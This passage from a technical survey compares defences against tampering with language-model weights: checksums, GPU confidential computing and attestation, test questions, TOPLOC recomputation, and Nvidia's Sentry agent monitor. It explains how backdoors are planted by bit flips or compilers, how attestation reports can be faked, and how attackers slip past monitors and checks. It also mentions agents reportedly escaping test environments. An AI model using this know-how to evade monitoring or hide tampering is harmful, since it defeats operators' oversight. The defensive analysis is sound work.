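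The alternative is to check the weights as the model uses them, as RADAR does. A typical language model reads nearly all its weights for every word it generates, so this adds little memory traffic. But the checks have to be part of the matrix kernels, which engineers have tuned to the hardware, and any extra work slows the generation of every word.

Periodic checks work fairly well against Rowhammer attacks on weights. A weak cell usually flips in only one direction, so the attacker cannot easily undo the damage, and the wrong bit stays in place until a check finds it. If a check runs every second, the model uses the altered weight for half a second on average.

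An attacker who can write to memory freely can also change the weights, wait for the model to give the answer they want, and then restore the original values. In the example above, the GPU needs at least 21 milliseconds to generate one word. Changing a weight for that one step could be enough to turn "unlikely" into "likely", and a randomly timed check would have about a 2% chance of reading the weight during those 21 milliseconds. Li and colleagues cite this weakness of periodic checks as a reason to check continuously.

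Checking once a second is also too slow to stop a page table attack like the one by Lin and colleagues, because the attack's final step took less than a millisecond.

### Who guards the checker

An attacker who controls the host can switch off the checker, change its reference values or suppress its alarms. Li and colleagues exclude this attacker. They assume that the operating system is sound and that the reference values are in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer does not work.

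If the checker is a separate program with its own page tables, an attacker who can edit those tables can make it read an intact copy of the weights while the model uses altered ones. It is safer for the checker to use the same addresses as the model, so that both read the same data.

A second machine could hold the reference values and request a new checksum at unpredictable times, sending a fresh random key with each request so that the attacker cannot replay an old result. But an attacker with an intact copy of the weights could still calculate the correct checksum from that copy. Some part of the system has to be out of the attacker's reach, and confidential computing is meant to provide that part in hardware.

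### Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

Confidential computing protects a customer's program from the owner of the machine it runs on. The program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's operating system never receives. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with the H100.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the H100's version works, because Nvidia has published few details. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a set of secret keys when they start. The host can observe the connection between them, so the virtual machine encrypts its data before sending it to the GPU. The GPU decrypts the data into a protected region of its own memory, and a hardware firewall keeps the host out.

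The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register positions from the host, and 99.78% returned zero when the protection was on. But 1,042 positions returned other values. Nvidia does not document what these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are harmless.

On the H100, the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory. Sources disagree about its successors, the Blackwell GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100 adds GPU memory encryption, although no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as unencrypted on both generations, because encrypting and decrypting them at every access would be too slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the links between the processor and the GPU, and between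 GPUs, as encrypted, but describes data in GPU memory only as protected. The later papers make it more likely that access controls, rather than encryption, protect the weights on Blackwell too.

Access controls stop the host from reading or writing the weights, but a physical disturbance in the memory chip can bypass them. If Rowhammer ever worked on these GPUs, flipping a bit in an unencrypted weight would change only that weight. Memory encryption would make the flip much less useful to an attacker. It typically works on 16-byte blocks, and flipping one bit in an encrypted block makes the whole block random after decryption. In bfloat16, that is eight random weights. Each has an even chance of having a 1 in its top exponent bit, so at least one of them will in 255 cases out of 256. The attacker could ruin the model but could not plant a precise backdoor.

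The GPUs with known Rowhammer flips all belong to the older Ampere generation, which doesn't support confidential computing. Confidential computing is more useful against attacks from the host. Nvidia designed it on the assumption that an attacker may control the host's devices and management controller, where Eclypsium's attack starts. Encrypted memory and the GPU's firewall should block writes from there.

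Gu and colleagues found gaps in the H100's protection, which they reported to Nvidia. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the accompanying information readable, including pointers that mark the next command. A malicious host could change these pointers to reorder, repeat or skip commands. Gu and colleagues did not use these gaps to alter a model. They could not assess how CUDA transfers programs' data, because that software is closed-source.

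### What attestation measures

Attestation gives a customer evidence that the protection is on. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. A report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The report also lists the driver and firmware versions.

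The customer's virtual machine verifies the signature, checks with Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the hashes with Nvidia's published reference values. If a value does not match, the GPU fails the check. The main processor supplies a separate signed report on the software that the virtual machine loaded at startup.

The GPU's report does not cover the weights or the kernels. A customer can add them by having the virtual machine hash the model file and the compiled program before it loads them. Even then, a valid report shows only that a particular program was loaded on genuine hardware, not that the program computes the same function as the original model. A program infected by ImpNet has a valid hash, and so does a DcL-BD model compiled by an official compiler.

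The hashes also record only what was loaded, so the report stays the same if a buffer overflow later changes the weights, as in the attack by Guo and colleagues. Confidential computing would not prevent that attack either, because the change comes from inside the protected region.

### TEE.fail and other physical attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the processors that this protection depends on. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. They built the device from ordinary electronic parts for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

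The attack works because the processor's encryption is deterministic, which means that writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted data. Suppose a program repeatedly stores either 0 or 1 at one address, depending on the next bit of a secret key. The attacker sees two encrypted patterns in some order. After working out which pattern means 1, they can read the key without breaking the encryption. Intel (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary that translates encrypted data back into the original.

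The researchers extracted secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. Such a key lets an attacker sign a false report for any computer, even one with no protection. An attacker with physical access to one machine could therefore deceive the customers of many others.

The attack also undermines Nvidia's protection without breaking into the GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. The attacker can therefore take a genuine report from one GPU and show it to a customer whose model is running unprotected on another. This affects the H100, H200, B100 and B200. The recording device does not change any weights, but once the model is running unprotected, the attacker can alter it freely while the customer sees a valid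 report.

WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail, targeted an older generation of Intel server processors with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail showed that moving to DDR5 did not prevent such attacks.

Intel responded to TEE.fail by restating its position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any fixes. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's design is meant to withstand an attacker who intercepts traffic between the processor and the GPU, but not one who opens the GPU's package to probe its memory.

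These replies are consistent with what the manufacturers had promised. But the cloud provider's own staff are best placed to install such a device, and many customers use confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the provider. For now, they still have to trust its physical security. Tying each GPU's report to one virtual machine would stop the attacker from borrowing a report, although the attacker could still use a stolen processor key.

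### Nvidia's platform for AI agents

Nvidia announced a hardware security architecture for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own) at a conference in Berlin on 21 October 2026. Its main parts had appeared in September as the Open Agent Safety Platform. NVIDIA (2026) says that AI laboratories had reported agents breaking out of their test environments, and argues that agents need independent security controls.

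The architecture divides the work between separate chips. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems run the model and Vera processors run the agent and its tools. A program called OpenShell confines the agent to a restricted environment, and another called Sentry monitors the agent from a BlueField-4, a data processing unit. In Nvidia's largest systems, all the agent's communication with the model passes through this chip.

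Nvidia says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it attempts something forbidden, according to Globes' *Nvidia unveils Israel-developed AI agent protection architecture* (2026). Sentry runs on its own chip, so an agent that takes over the main processor cannot simply switch it off.

In a report on Eclypsium's findings, 何 describes the platform as a protection against hardware attacks. Nvidia's own descriptions cover what agents do, such as which tools and files they use, and do not mention checking a model's weights. If someone tampered with a model to make it copy confidential files, Sentry might block the copying. A false forecast about Taiwan or bad medical advice would not trigger a block, because giving an answer breaks no rule.

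A separate chip would still be a good place to keep a weight checker and its reference values. The chip would need strong protection of its own, because a data processing unit is one of the two devices where Eclypsium's attack can start.

### Questions with known answers

An operator can also look for tampering by checking the model's answers. The simplest way is to record its answers to a set of test questions while it is known to be sound, then regularly ask the same questions and compare the answers. This quickly reveals an attack that ruins the whole model, like the one in *GPUHammer*.

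Subtler changes need many more questions. If an attack changes a share p of ordinary answers, the probability that n random questions reveal it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

OneFlip reduced accuracy by about 6 in 10,000. If it changed that share of the answers, an operator would need about 5,000 test pictures for a 95% chance of seeing a difference. The test would not reveal the backdoor itself unless some pictures contained the trigger. Similarly, a test would reveal Eclypsium's altered forecast only if it included a question about Taiwan.

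Comparing the model's scores makes the test far more sensitive, because a changed weight can alter the scores without changing the answer. With the same GPU, program and batch, the scores will often repeat down to the last bit, in which case any difference is suspicious. A few questions could check most of a model's weights this way. But an attacker who controls the host might recognise the test questions and answer them with an intact copy of the model, so the questions should look like ordinary requests and change often.

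### Recomputing answers on a second machine

Another approach is to rerun a sample of real requests on a machine the attacker does not control. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for customers to check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. The method can also detect some kinds of tampering.

The second machine's results may not be identical to the first's, because different GPUs round differently. TOPLOC therefore compares the largest values in the model's last hidden layer, which are less sensitive to rounding. The model turns this layer's values into scores for possible next words. In 2,000 test queries, the exponents of the 64 largest values were identical 99.2% of the time.

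For every 32 words or word fragments it generates, the first machine records the 128 largest of these values and their positions. To save space, it stores them as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. With only two points, the polynomial would be a straight line. If the values were 10 at position 3 and 16 at position 5, the line would be y = 3x + 1, so the machine could store 3 and 1 instead of all four numbers. Each record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the complete hidden layer in Llama 3.1 8B.

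The second machine runs the finished text through the model and compares its own values with the record. It is much faster than the first because it can process all the words at once. It rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median.

| What differed between the two machines | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
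|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention layers | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| A hidden instruction to avoid the subjects of poverty and homelessness | At least 74 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests. Recording took 0.26 milliseconds per word and checking took 81 milliseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. By comparison, zkLLM took 986 seconds to create a cryptographic proof of the computation and 803 seconds to check it.

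The smallest detectable change is much larger than these perfect results suggest. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, and warn that minor changes to a prompt or slight fine-tuning are much harder to detect. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker shifts each of 4,096 hidden values by 0.025, in whichever direction favours the word "likely", and that the weights connecting them to that word's score average 0.02 in size. The score rises by

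4,096 × 0.025 × 0.02 ≈ 2

As calculated earlier, that is enough to raise the word's probability from 20% to about 65%. But bfloat16 numbers just above 4 are 0.03 apart, so a hidden value in that range would change by about one step, well within the tolerance of ten steps.

An attacker can also avoid the comparison, because TOPLOC does not check how the model gets from the hidden values to the chosen word. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a company could write the text with a cheaper model, then run that text through the advertised model and pass the test. An attacker who changed only the final table of weights, which turns hidden values into word scores, could pass for the same reason. To close this gap, the second machine would also have to calculate the word scores and check that the first machine's choices were plausible.

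Detection also depends on how many requests the operator checks. If the operator checks a random 1% of requests, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes at least one altered answer when an attack changes 100 answers, but only a 1% chance when it changes one. As in the earlier comparison of compilers, the second machine should run the original model without compiling it.

### Which defence works against which attack

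The table compares these defences with the main attacks. "Recomputing" means running a sample of requests through the original, uncompiled model and comparing the hidden values and the word scores. The last column gives the most direct protection against each attack, including protections from earlier sections.

| Attack | Checksums on loaded weights | Confidential computing and attestation | Questions with known answers | Recomputing | Most direct protection |
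|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model file | No, the reference comes from the false file | Only if the report includes the file's hash | If ordinary answers change | Yes, if the change is large enough | Signed file |
| Infected compiler (ImpNet) | No | No, confirms that the infected program was loaded | No | Only on inputs with the trigger | Proof that covers the finished machine code |
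| Rounding backdoor (DcL-BD) | No | No, confirms an official compiler's output | No | Only on inputs with the trigger | Compiled program that matches the original to the last bit |
| Buffer overflow that overwrites weights | Yes | No, the change comes from inside | If the damage is widespread | Yes, if the change is large enough | Checks on every memory access |
| Rowhammer flip that ruins a model (GPUHammer) | Yes | Not available on the vulnerable GPUs | Yes | Yes | ECC, though stronger attacks can get past it |
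| Rowhammer flip that adds a backdoor (OneFlip) | Yes, if the checksum covers all bits | Where memory is encrypted, the flip causes random damage instead | Unlikely | Only on inputs with the trigger | ECC, with the same limit |
| Altered GPU code (GPUBreach) | Only if they also cover the code | Not available on the vulnerable GPUs | Yes | Yes | ECC and protected page tables |
| Direct writes by a privileged attacker (Eclypsium) | Only if the attacker cannot reach the checker | Should block it | Only if a question covers the subject | Only if the sample includes an altered answer and the change is large enough | IOMMU and secure management controllers |
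| Model running unprotected behind a false report (TEE.fail) | No, the attacker controls the checker | No, the report is false | Only if a question covers the change | Only if the sample includes an altered answer and the change is large enough | Physical security of the servers |
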